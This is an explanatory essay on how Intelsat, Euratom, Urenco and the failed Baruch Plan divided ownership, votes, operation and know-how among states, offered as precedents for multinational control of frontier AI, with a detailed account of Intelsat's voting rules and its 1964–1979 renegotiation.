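# Intelsat, Urenco and Euratom as Precedents for Multinational Control of Frontier AI

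## What it means to put a national technology under multinational ownership

Internationalization means moving ownership or control of a technology from one state, or its companies, to a body that several states govern. Three examples date from 1957 to 1970. Euratom pooled nuclear research and fuel among six European states, Intelsat built a worldwide system of communications satellites, and Urenco joined British, West German and Dutch work on enriching uranium. All three technologies had paying customers and mattered to governments for power and prestige as well as profit.

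Interest in these bodies has revived because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which private companies now develop. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, offers Intelsat as a model for states that might one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can match the most able people at practically all economically valuable mental work. Whether any of the older bodies is a useful model depends on exactly what its members shared, which differs considerably from one body to the next.

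### The three bodies

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and managed satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. Its founding text, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 and named 19 countries as prospective members. The United States took part through COMSAT, a private company that began on 1 February 1963 under a mandate from a 1962 act of Congress (COMSAT, 1978). A definitive agreement replaced the interim terms in February 1973. Intelsat passed into private ownership in 2001.

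Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is older and much broader. In the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957), Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to run a common research programme, create a common market in nuclear goods and secure fuel for every user on equal terms. They set up a Supply Agency to secure the fuel, and its powers are sweeping on paper. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) still gives it a right of option, or first call, on nuclear materials produced in member states and an exclusive right to conclude contracts for supplying them.

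Urenco enriches uranium using gas centrifuges. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the form whose atoms split readily enough to drive most reactors, and enrichment raises that share. A centrifuge spins a uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier atoms drift outward and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. A plant passes the gas through many centrifuges in turn to enrich it further. Power reactors generally need uranium enriched to a few per cent and bombs need far more, but the same kind of machine can produce both. A state that can fuel its own reactors by centrifuge is therefore some way towards being able to make a weapon.

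Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed their centrifuge treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970 (*Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, UK Treaty Series, 1971). A British government statement had already described the plan (Hansard, 1969). One joint enterprise, with headquarters in Britain, would own and operate the enrichment plants, and another, with headquarters in Germany, would design and build them. The first plants would be at Capenhurst in England and at Almelo. Urenco grew out of this arrangement.

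| Body | Founding date | Founding members | Shared asset | Who held the technology beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | Treaty signed 1957 | Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, West Germany | Research programme, title to fissile material, fuel supply | The United States led and stayed outside; the six had national programmes of unequal size |
| Intelsat | 20 August 1964 | 19 listed countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and 15 in Western Europe | Communications satellites and their control facilities | The United States, by a wide margin |
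| Urenco | Treaty signed 4 March 1970, in force 19 July 1971 | Britain, West Germany, Netherlands | Centrifuge enrichment plants and the technology behind them | Each of the three had its own centrifuge programme |

Both nuclear bodies rely on safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material from its declared use. The Commission, Euratom's executive, employs inspectors who check operators' records, and it can impose penalties on firms ranging from a warning to the withdrawal of their nuclear material. Safeguards do not amount to a ban on weapons, though. Article 84 of the Euratom treaty exempts material undergoing special processing for defence, so a member could keep a military programme alongside the civil one. The Almelo partners went further by undertaking that their joint enterprises would not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons,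 and they applied safeguards to verify this.

### Ownership, votes, operation and know-how

Governments that put a technology under international control can decide separately whether to share or keep four things: legal ownership of the asset, the votes that decide what happens to it, its day-to-day operation, and the technical knowledge needed to build another one. People often treat these as one thing when they discuss international control. The founding treaties show how much the arrangements for one can differ from those for another.

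Ownership can mean very little. Article 86 of the Euratom treaty makes special fissile materials, broadly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives whoever properly holds them an unlimited right to use and consume them, subject to safeguards and a few other duties. The holder also bears any change in the material's value, because Article 89 requires accounting that leaves the Community with neither gain nor loss. National utilities and laboratories therefore had nearly everything an owner would normally want from the fuel, although the Community held title to it.

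Intelsat's members owned its satellites jointly, but an American company, COMSAT, managed and operated them. Under the 1964 text, the members held undivided shares in proportion to what each had paid, so a foreign telephone administration could own several per cent of a satellite. A committee of the members' representatives set policy. COMSAT prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, selected most contractors and signed contracts in its own name, subject to the committee's approval of the larger ones.

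Inventions and data arising directly from Intelsat contracts went to the committee, and every member could use them royalty-free, but only for equipment in the Intelsat system. The agreement excluded anything to do with launchers from this sharing. The same rockets could carry warheads, as Forethought notes, and the American government had a monopoly on the rockets. The committee had the power to approve the launch programme and the choice of rocket, so its European members could vote on launches without learning how to carry one out.

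The Almelo partners treated know-how as what most needed joint control. Their Joint Committee must approve any transfer of centrifuge information to anyone outside the three countries, any licensing of its use there and any export of the equipment. Each government has one vote on the committee, and every decision must be unanimous.

Unanimity is the simplest voting rule, and it gives each member a veto over every decision. The alternative is weighted voting, in which members' votes differ in size, usually according to investment or use. Weighted voting often requires a supermajority, a set share of the votes above one half. A member's power then depends on which combinations of members can pass or block a decision, so its percentage of the votes can be misleading.

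The annex to Intelsat's 1964 agreement lists the United States with a 61 per cent share, Britain with 8.4, and France and West Germany with 6.1 each. An ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. However, a decision on any of a list of important matters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all. The other 18 members had 39 votes between them, so they could never outvote the United States, but it needed the support of some of them on those matters.

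Euratom's research and investment budget followed a different voting rule. France and West Germany had 30 votes each, Italy 23, Belgium 9, the Netherlands 7 and Luxembourg 1, and a budget needed 67 votes to pass. No state could block it alone, since the other five always had at least 70. France and West Germany together had only 60, so they needed a partner, and the Netherlands had just enough votes. The research programmes that the budget funded, however, required unanimity, so Luxembourg could block them just as France could.

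For a frontier AI developer, the same four questions would be who owns the company and its data centres, whose votes decide what it trains and releases, whose staff run it, and who has copies of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can run). A government could give up a large shareholding and still control the votes, the staff and the weights. It is hard to assess a proposal for "joint control" until its author has answered all four questions.

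### Three different bargains

The founding governments also stood in quite different positions towards the technology they were sharing.

The United States led in satellite technology and shared Intelsat with other countries, though it could have built the system without its partners' engineering. According to Forethought, COMSAT raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share issue and had contracted for the first satellite before the interim agreements existed. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. The United States did need foreign cooperation, because a satellite link requires a ground station at each end, and foreign governments had to build those stations or let Americans build them. It chose a joint system before it had any serious plan for how one would work.

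The United States made limited concessions in 1964. It kept a majority of the votes, the manager's job and the rockets. Its larger concession was a promise to negotiate permanent terms later. Under the definitive agreement that followed, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), Intelsat itself came to own the satellites, and no member of its board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Of the three cases, this is the closest precedent for a leading state handing over control, and the handover took most of a decade.

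The United States was well ahead in nuclear technology and encouraged the six founding states to form Euratom, but it did not sign the treaty, so it placed none of its own plants, patents or policies under the Community's votes. American support may have mattered a great deal to Euratom's creation, but it is weak evidence about whether a leading state will accept being outvoted.

Urenco was a merger of three national centrifuge programmes. The preamble to the Almelo treaty notes the progress all three countries had already made with the centrifuge, and Article I gives each the right to an equal interest in the joint enterprises. The same article states the enterprises' commercial aim of competing with other sources of enriched uranium. The three countries were new to the market and joined forces against established suppliers, each sharing its own work in return for its partners' work.

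The difference matters for AI because proposals differ in who would do the sharing. If the United States, or an American company, put the most advanced models under a joint body, Intelsat would be the only one of the three precedents in which a leader did something similar. Urenco would be more relevant to a merger of several middle-sized national AI programmes. Euratom would be the closer parallel if American allies pooled their research and computing power with Washington's approval but without the United States as a member.

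### The Baruch Plan and the limits of three cases

People study these three bodies as precedents because all three were established and lasted for decades. But a sample of survivors cannot show how often such projects succeed, or whether a feature they share, such as weighted voting, helped them survive, since failed projects may have had it too. The comparison should therefore include at least one failure, the most ambitious being the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

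Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The plan built on the Acheson-Lilienthal report of that March, which was chiefly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, from uranium supplies onward, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, so that it would always know enough to recognise a secret bomb project. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages, and would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

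The order of those steps was a central point of dispute. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946) reported by telegram to Washington. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the American plan that October as a way of preserving a monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, records that ten members of the commission voted for the report containing Baruch's proposals, that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and that the plan went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. Better terms might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never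 have given up the bomb.

The Baruch Plan was broader in scope than the three arrangements that survived. It would have moved ownership, operation and know-how to an international body more or less together, and removed the great powers' veto over punishment. The founders of Intelsat, Euratom and Urenco each shared some of these things and kept others. But the Baruch Plan also concerned a weapon and needed a rival's consent, so the comparison can't establish that partial sharing works and total sharing fails.

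The three successes provide no evidence about how a joint AI project that included both the United States and China would fare. Their founding members were Western European states, the United States and a few of its close partners. West Germany and the Netherlands belonged to all three bodies, and Britain, France, Italy and Belgium each belonged to two. The Soviet Union joined none of them at the start. Because all three bodies came from one alliance in one period of the Cold War, they are closer to a single case with variations than to three independent tests.

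These precedents can still support more modest conclusions. Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept, and one case is enough to show that such an arrangement is possible. The treaties and the disputes that followed also show how particular clauses worked once members' interests diverged, which does not require a large sample. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reached a similar view after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of that analogy point out that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect, and developed in large part by private actors. Hatz accepts these differences and argues that they can make a precedent useful, since finding out why an arrangement that suited uranium would not suit AI is itself a result.

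## Intelsat's founding terms and the United States' majority, 1961–1968

The United States committed to a shared satellite system in the spring of 1961, three years before it had any partners. That April the Soviet Union put the first man into space, and two days later President Kennedy asked aides how the country could win the space race, according to Forethought. Communications satellites were a good answer because the United States already led in them. Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's Space Council, described the lead as only "a little bit" in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984). In May Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system in the same speech to Congress that proposed the moon landing.

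### Why the United States wanted partners

American officials wanted a system quickly because of a technical lead, but they wanted to own it jointly with other countries largely because of their aims in the developing world. According to Forethought, they wanted to keep newly independent countries from turning communist, spread American culture among them and loosen their ties to former colonial powers. A system that Washington imposed would have been poor propaganda for these aims.

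Historians disagree about how generous the plan was. Hugh Slotten, in his 2022 history of Intelsat's origins, takes the wish to win hearts and minds seriously. Siddiqi (2025) finds Slotten too kind in a review of the book, *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, and suggests that the United States offered postcolonial states small favours in return for rules that would keep it dominant for decades. The negotiations fit Siddiqi's reading better, since Washington invited few countries from outside Western Europe.

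The government also feared a monopoly by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company. The Eisenhower administration had left satellite research to a private company, which Welsh understood to mean AT&T. In March 1961 Welsh recommended that the government pay for the research instead. Officials expected AT&T to serve only developed countries and to use medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so continuous service needs a fleet of them. A satellite in synchronous orbit, about 22,300 miles up, stays above one spot on Earth, so simple ground stations over a vast area can use it.

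The system required some foreign cooperation. Besides ground stations abroad, it needed radio frequencies that other countries would keep clear, and these had to be approved by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose members allocate frequencies by agreement. At a conference in 1959, the United States had struggled to persuade other governments to give up scarce frequencies. Its officials lobbied hard before another conference in 1963 and secured a large block, despite resistance largely from poorer countries. Washington therefore no longer needed the Europeans' help with frequencies when it began to negotiate with them over ownership.

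The United States still needed other countries' ground stations. According to NASA, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan had stations by the time Intelsat's first satellite was launched in 1965. Grosselin argues in the *Space Force Journal* that stations compatible with American satellites were already giving the United States influence in developing countries by about 1964. Brazil was the only developing country on NASA's list, so most of that influence must have come later.

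### The fight over ownership and the 1962 act

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about who should own the American part of the system. According to Forethought's account of the Space Council's 1961 debates, the State Department favoured public ownership because it wanted to negotiate with other governments itself, and the Justice Department favoured it to guard against monopoly. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it feared that legislation would cause delay. Welsh, who drafted the administration's bill, dropped public ownership because he believed Congress would never pass it.

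Two senators then attacked the bill from opposite sides. Wayne Morse wanted government ownership because he doubted that a private monopoly would serve the public. Robert Kerr introduced a rival bill that reserved the shares for telecommunications carriers, at a million dollars each. The carrier with the most business would have received the most shares, which would have given AT&T control of the company.

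The final act split COMSAT's shares between carriers and the general public. Each group elected six directors and the President appointed the other three. Welsh had opposed this arrangement because it blurred whether the company was private. COMSAT sold ten million shares at $20 each in June 1964, half to 163 carriers and half to more than 130,000 members of the public, according to its tenth-anniversary history. AT&T held about 2.9 million shares at the end of 1972, a very large stake but not a majority.

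Welsh remembered the bill passing easily, by 354 votes to 9 in the House and 66 to 11 in the Senate, but a State Department official told the COMSAT History Project that a filibuster had gone on for several weeks. Some of the senators involved in it objected that the draft left COMSAT to work out the basis for international cooperation, with the State Department mostly advising. Kennedy signed the act on 31 August 1962. It committed the United States to a commercial system built in cooperation with other countries and made a regulated private corporation the American participant. It also allowed the government to build separate systems for its own special needs.

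### The 1964 negotiations

The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a February meeting in Rome, judged that American bargaining power might be at its peak in the system's early years, while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the eventual organisation, perhaps in return for letting COMSAT manage the system in the meantime.

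Renting channels on American satellites was an alternative to joint ownership. Several European governments had shown interest in it, and the officials noted that it would be simpler and would keep the most managerial control in the United States. European interest in investing revived largely because Britain indicated that it might put money in, and investors would expect a say in how COMSAT spent their money.

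Twenty-two European governments formed the European Conference on Satellite Communications before they began bargaining. COMSAT tried to avoid dealing with the conference. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, reported in March 1964 that the company preferred to negotiate with each country separately (*Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*). The conference replied that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". A British official told the Americans that London and Paris agreed on every point and were leading the rest of Europe.

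Chayes was in an awkward position. If the State Department pressed COMSAT to negotiate, it would take the blame for the outcome, and most of Congress wanted the department to stay out. But the Europeans were losing patience. On 23 March Chayes told them that an American delegation would arrive on 6 April.

The talks became harder when the Defense Department proposed reserving about half the capacity of COMSAT's satellites for the American government. The European conference called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in such a system. Documents in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* show the plan also had opponents in Washington. Representative Chet Holifield objected to tying sensitive military communications to a company that had to pay dividends, and President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, James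 O'Connell, warned that the plan would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. Military forces eventually built separate systems, as the 1962 act had allowed.

In February 1964 the Soviet Union agreed to talks that the United States had proposed a year earlier. Chayes recommended waiting until June, when negotiations with the Europeans would be far enough along that Soviet participation would pose minimal risk. At Geneva in June, Soviet delegates complained that the plan based American control on telephone traffic and took little account of television, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. They also objected that the founders would set the terms for countries that joined later. The Americans answered that the country which had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence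 at first.

The Europeans accepted temporary American control in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. Article IX of the agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series, required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The committee's report had to represent "all shades of opinion" and consider whether a permanent organisation with its own international staff should replace the interim structure. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, aiming to have new terms in force by 1970.

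That date was only a target, because Article XV kept the interim agreement in effect until permanent arrangements replaced it. If the talks stalled, the United States would keep its majority. The other members had some leverage, since any government could leave on three months' notice after settling its share of the costs.

### How the votes added up

Forethought gives the first American share as 60.1 per cent, but the treaty's annex lists it as 61.0. The difference determines whether the United States was guaranteed a majority. Article XII limited new members to 17 per cent in total and reduced existing shares in proportion to make room for them, so the United States would keep at least 83 per cent of its original share. That is 50.6 per cent if it started with 61.0, but 49.9 per cent if it started with 60.1. Forethought also says that the share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so its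 60.1 is probably a mistake.

Each country's share reflected its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, the estimates also included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A member's share set both its votes and its contribution to an estimated cost of $200 million. Members could decline to contribute more than that sum required, but their votes would fall accordingly. So while the interim terms lasted, COMSAT could lose its majority only by choosing not to invest or by leaving.

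The rule requiring 12.5 votes beyond the American 61 covered fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, contracts above $500,000, launches, charges to users and COMSAT's fee as manager. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days. The table shows how many votes various partners could add under the original shares.

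| Partners voting with the United States | Votes they add | Enough for a major decision (12.5)? | Enough under the 60-day rule (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| Britain and Canada | 12.15 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan, Italy and Switzerland | 12.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and either France or West Germany | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
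| All 15 European members | 30.5 | Yes | Yes |

The United States needed the votes of at least two allies to pass a major decision. Two were enough only if they were Britain and either France or West Germany. Canada, Australia and Japan together would have left it four votes short, so at the outset every major decision needed some European support.

The 15 European members could therefore block a major decision if they voted together. But if the three non-European allies sided with Washington, European members with a combined four votes could defeat the block by joining them. Britain, France or West Germany could do this alone, and Italy and Switzerland could do it together.

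The 60-day rule removed even that block on the decisions the United States was most anxious not to delay. These were the choice of satellites for basic global coverage, and the budget items, contracts and launches connected with that goal or with the first experimental satellite. On these decisions, Canada, Australia and Japan could supply exactly the 8.5 votes Washington needed to override a united Europe, but only if all three agreed. The exact match is unlikely to be an accident. Charges, ground station standards, COMSAT's fee and later improvements to the system always needed 12.5 votes.

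New members changed these sums, because the thresholds stayed fixed while the founders' votes shrank. The three non-European allies fell below 8.5 votes as soon as another country joined. If new members reached the 17 per cent limit, those three would have about 7.1 votes and Western Europe 25.3. The United States could then pass a major decision with the new members' 17 votes and no other founder's support, provided the smaller new members had combined their shares to qualify for committee seats. Admitting more countries reduced the United States' votes but gave it a wider choice of partners.

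The agreement directed the committee to seek unanimity, and Forethought reports that it made most decisions that way, so formal votes were rare. The voting thresholds probably mattered most before meetings, when members worked out whose agreement they needed.

### COMSAT as owner, manager and buyer

COMSAT owned the largest share of the satellites, cast the American votes on the committee and managed the system that the committee supervised. The other members paid their contributions to COMSAT, in dollars or a currency convertible into dollars. In May 1965 American regulators gave COMSAT sole responsibility for the first three ground stations in the United States, so it was a user of the system too.

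The agreement put some limits on this concentration of roles. COMSAT could not set its own fee alone, because that required 12.5 votes beyond its own. It had to give committee members the information they needed to do their jobs. The committee could also choose technicians from other countries to help assess designs, but only with COMSAT's consent. These rules let the partners check the manager's work, but did not create a second organisation that could do that work.

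The partners also inherited decisions that COMSAT had made without them. COMSAT ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, from the American company Hughes on 16 April 1964, four months before the agreement opened for signature. Leonard Jaffe, a NASA official, told the COMSAT History Project that COMSAT had essentially bought another Syncom, NASA's experimental synchronous satellite. The agreement kept existing contracts in force and made every member pay its share of what COMSAT had already spent. If all the European members joined, they would together pay 30.5 per cent of Early Bird's cost.

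For later contracts, Article X put quality, price and prompt delivery first. COMSAT was to spread the work among members, roughly in proportion to their shares, only when bids were comparable on all three. Even then, about 61 per cent of the work would have gone to the United States. These terms were little help to European companies with no experience of building communications satellites. Hughes won the contract for the second series in 1965, and TRW, another American company, won the third in 1966.

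The rules on inventions gave the partners more, though with gaps. The royalty-free sharing described earlier applied to work under new Intelsat contracts, but for Early Bird, COMSAT only had to use its "best efforts" to obtain the same rights. If members needed inventions that a contractor already owned in order to use the new work, the committee was to seek fair and reasonable terms, which could mean paying. The sharing excluded rockets, but members did not have to help pay for developing them.

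### The first satellites

Early Bird reached orbit in April 1965 and began commercial service on 28 June. It raised transatlantic telephone capacity by nearly two-thirds and was the only means of sending live television across the Atlantic. By the end of the year it had provided 150 telephone half-circuits, each covering one end of a connection, and 80 hours of television, according to NASA.

A motor failure in October 1966 left the first satellite of the second series in the wrong orbit. NASA, as a customer, used much of the system's early capacity for its own communications network. The third series completed global coverage in 1969 by adding the Indian Ocean. That was still fast, but it missed the 1964 agreement's target of the latter part of 1967.

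More than 60 countries had joined Intelsat by the end of the 1960s, and 28 members were operating 50 ground stations, according to the University of Otago. The committee met its deadline for proposing permanent arrangements, delivering its report in December 1968.

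## How the United States gave up its Intelsat majority, 1969–1979

The United States could legally have kept its majority in Intelsat indefinitely, because the 1964 terms stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones. Its partners had a promise of negotiations but no way to impose a result. Even so, the United States lost both its majority and its power to block decisions alone when a new agreement took effect in 1973. By 1979 COMSAT had also handed over management of the system.

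### Opening positions

The United States made the first offer in October 1967, more than a year before the formal talks began. It gave Intelsat's governing committee a plan, *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), under which no member could cast more than half the votes, so the United States would give up its outright majority.

The plan protected American influence in other ways. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so a member with more than a third could still block them, and COMSAT would stay on as manager. It also tied each member's investment and votes to its actual use of the satellites, recalculated every year, instead of the telephone forecasts used in 1964. The American share was already falling as new countries joined. Britain's had dropped from 8.4 to 7.3 per cent by late 1968. All the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so the United States must have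 had about 53 per cent.

The committee's report of December 1968 listed competing proposals and graded the support for each, from "unanimous" down to "proposal". American officials copied these grades into the notes of their own draft treaty. Everyone agreed that Intelsat should have an assembly and a governing board, but few members wanted to keep COMSAT as manager, and the passages on doing so had only the two lowest grades. Other members wanted an international secretariat. France suggested a compromise in which COMSAT would do the technical work while a secretariat carried out policy and managed the money.

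A substantial majority also wanted Intelsat to have legal personality, so that it could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Until then it had been a joint venture, which American law treated as a partnership, and COMSAT or another member acted on its behalf. COMSAT's lawyers warned in February 1969 that the change might cost the company several million dollars a year in tax. They also saw that some partners wanted the change in order to depend less on COMSAT. The State Department's lawyers thought the government could avoid the tax problem. They conceded that the Europeans had a point, since it would be awkward for an Intelsat with its own managers to operate without legal status.

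In October 1968 the European governments, still negotiating through their joint conference, demanded that neither the largest member nor the largest two or three together be able to force or block a decision. A month later, in the U.S. government's *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, State Department officials concluded that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable". They advised trying to get something in return for giving it up, such as an assurance that COMSAT would remain manager for a set number of years.

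The same officials considered how to give up the veto while losing as little influence as possible. Rather than cut the number of American votes, they preferred a rule that one or two members could not block a decision on their own. The United States would then keep its full voting weight when it wanted a measure passed, and they expected that it could almost always find two allies when it wanted to block one.

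The United States wanted a single global network and proposed no provision for regional satellites outside Intelsat, but several European governments wanted the right to launch their own. If the Europeans insisted, the American delegation was prepared to accept regional systems that covered a compact area and were technically and economically compatible with Intelsat.

### From the first conference to the treaty

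The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. The American chairman, Leonard Marks, thought one session would be enough, and his government proposed to finish by 21 March. Sixteen European governments had already objected to the deadline and to the proposed voting rules. They wanted decisions by consensus, at least in the early rounds, so that a vote could not redirect money they had invested.

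The United States agreed to seek consensus but insisted that, if this failed, governments would vote on the text, with one vote each and a two-thirds majority required. The other members could therefore outvote the United States on the wording of the treaty. Requiring consensus would have prevented this, but it would also have let any one of more than 60 members block an agreement.

Developing countries had far more say in 1969 than in 1964. Only three of the seven countries that arranged the agenda for the committee on Intelsat's structure had been founders. The seven were Algeria, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, according to the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

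The first session ended on schedule without a treaty. According to Forethought, it left a preparatory committee, which met three times in 1969 to reduce the number of rival proposals. At a second conference, held from 16 February to 20 March 1970, Japan and Australia broke the deadlock by proposing a package of compromises. The United States had insisted on including both countries in the 1964 talks as a counterweight to Europe, but by 1970 they were acting as mediators.

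An international working group spent the rest of 1970 turning the package into a draft. The final conference opened on 14 April 1971, and changing the parts still in dispute required a two-thirds vote. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), Washburn, who by then led the American delegation and also chaired the conference, recalled that a further "mini-package" settled the remaining disputes that May, 27 months after the talks began. He remembered the French delegation as one of the most difficult throughout.

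The agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971. The 1964 text had not specified how its replacement would take effect, and officials worried that a member that disliked the new terms might claim the old ones still applied. English (1969), in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, proposed on behalf of COMSAT that the new agreement could take effect without every old member, provided that those that stayed out received a fair financial settlement.

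The final agreement needed approval from two-thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two-thirds of the investment shares. The United States still held more than half of those shares, so the agreement could not take effect without US approval. Enough members had approved by December 1972, and the agreement came into force on 12 February 1973.

### Who decided what

The agreement printed in the United Nations Treaty Series divides power among four organs and bars each from interfering with the others' responsibilities. A Party is a member government, and a Signatory is the government or telecommunications body that invests in the system and uses it. The United States was a Party, and COMSAT was its Signatory.

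**The Assembly of Parties**, in which each member government had one vote, normally met every two years. Substantive decisions needed two-thirds of those present and voting, and procedural decisions needed a simple majority. Article VII calls the Assembly Intelsat's principal organ, but on general policy and long-term aims it could only express views and make recommendations. Its stronger powers included deciding on treaty amendments, confirming the head of the executive and approving the executive's structure.

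The United States had wanted the Assembly's decisions to require a majority of members who together held two-thirds of the investment. It lost that argument, but this did it little harm. State Department officials had advised giving the Assembly whatever would raise its prestige without taking basic decisions away from the board. They had also accepted that an assembly with little real power would have to give every country an equal vote.

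**The Meeting of Signatories** brought the investors together every year. Article VIII gives each Signatory one vote and requires the same majorities as in the Assembly, although Forethought describes the votes as weighted by use. The Meeting could set general rules for charges, access by ground stations and the allotment of satellite capacity, but only on the Board's recommendation. It also set the minimum share needed for a seat on the Board and decided whether to accept the Board's proposals to raise the limit on capital.

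**The Board of Governors** ran the business, choosing satellites and approving contracts and budgets. It met at least four times a year. A Signatory with a large enough share had its own governor, and smaller ones could combine their shares to qualify. Five or more Signatories from one region could also share a governor, however small their combined share, but no more than five such groups were allowed. The treaty set a target of about 20 governors, not counting those from the regional groups.

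A governor's votes depended on how much the members he represented used the satellites for international traffic and certain kinds of domestic traffic, including links across the high seas, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii. Ordinary domestic use earned no votes, so a large country could not gain power over the global system by using it for internal telephone calls.

**The executive** carried out the Board's policies. A Secretary General was to lead it at first, followed by a Director General whom the Board would appoint and the Assembly would confirm. The Board could dismiss either for cause.

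### How a Board vote worked

The Board was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, a substantive proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of all the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total, and the other governors shared any excess equally.

Suppose the Board has 21 governors. The United States has 50 per cent of the votes, Britain 10, France 6 and West Germany 4. The other 17 governors hold the remaining 30 per cent between them, and three of these have only half a per cent each. The cap cuts the United States to 40 per cent, and the ten points it loses are divided equally among the other 20 governors, half a point each. Britain now has 10.5 per cent, France 6.5 and West Germany 4.5, while the three smallest governors have doubled their votes to one per cent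 each.

| Governors in favour | Number | Votes (per cent) | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes? | All but three governors (18)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France, West Germany | 4 | 61.5 | No | No | Fails |
| The same four and three others with 2 per cent each | 7 | 67.5 | Yes | No | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 20 | 60 | No | Yes | Passes |
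| Everyone except the United States, Britain and France | 18 | 43 | No | Yes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States and the three smallest governors | 17 | 57 | No | No | Fails |

Without the cap, the four largest members in this example would have had 70 per cent of the vote and could have passed the proposal in the first row alone. The cap meant that the United States needed at least 26.7 percentage points of the vote from other governors to win by weight. It had needed 12.5 under the interim terms, and a member with half the votes would have needed 16.7 under the United States' own 1967 plan.

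The cap left the American veto in place, because a member with 40 per cent could still prevent the others from reaching two-thirds. The "all but three" rule removed the veto by letting the other members pass a proposal over American opposition if they were nearly unanimous. To block a proposal, the United States now needed three more governors to withhold their support, whatever their voting shares. Absence and abstention had the same effect as voting against, since the rule counted only votes in favour.

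These rules met the European demand of October 1968 exactly. Three governors could not force a decision, because a weighted vote needed at least four, and they could not block one if all the others agreed. The United States had considered a rule under which it would need two allies to block a decision, but the final rules required three.

The treaty also stopped a member with 40 per cent of the votes from blocking a Board meeting by staying away. A meeting normally needed members with two-thirds of the votes to be present, but the Board could also meet if all but three governors attended. On procedural questions, each governor had one vote.

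### Moving management out of COMSAT

COMSAT gradually lost its role as Intelsat's manager. Article XII gave it a six-year contract from February 1973 for technical and operational management, while a Secretary General took over finance, administration and legal representation. France had suggested a similar division of work before the conference.

The Secretary General's position was weak. COMSAT answered directly to the Board, and under the treaty the Secretary General was neither to stand between them nor to supervise the company. He could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts, for instance, but could not take part. The treaty did allow the Board to give him a few technically qualified staff, so Intelsat could begin to build its own expertise.

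The treaty then set a series of deadlines:

- By the end of 1976, a Director General had to take office, with authority over all management, including COMSAT's work.
- By February 1977, the Board had to recommend a permanent structure, drawing on reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world.
- By February 1978, the Assembly had to adopt a structure.
- By February 1979, the new arrangements had to be fully in place, as COMSAT's contract ended.

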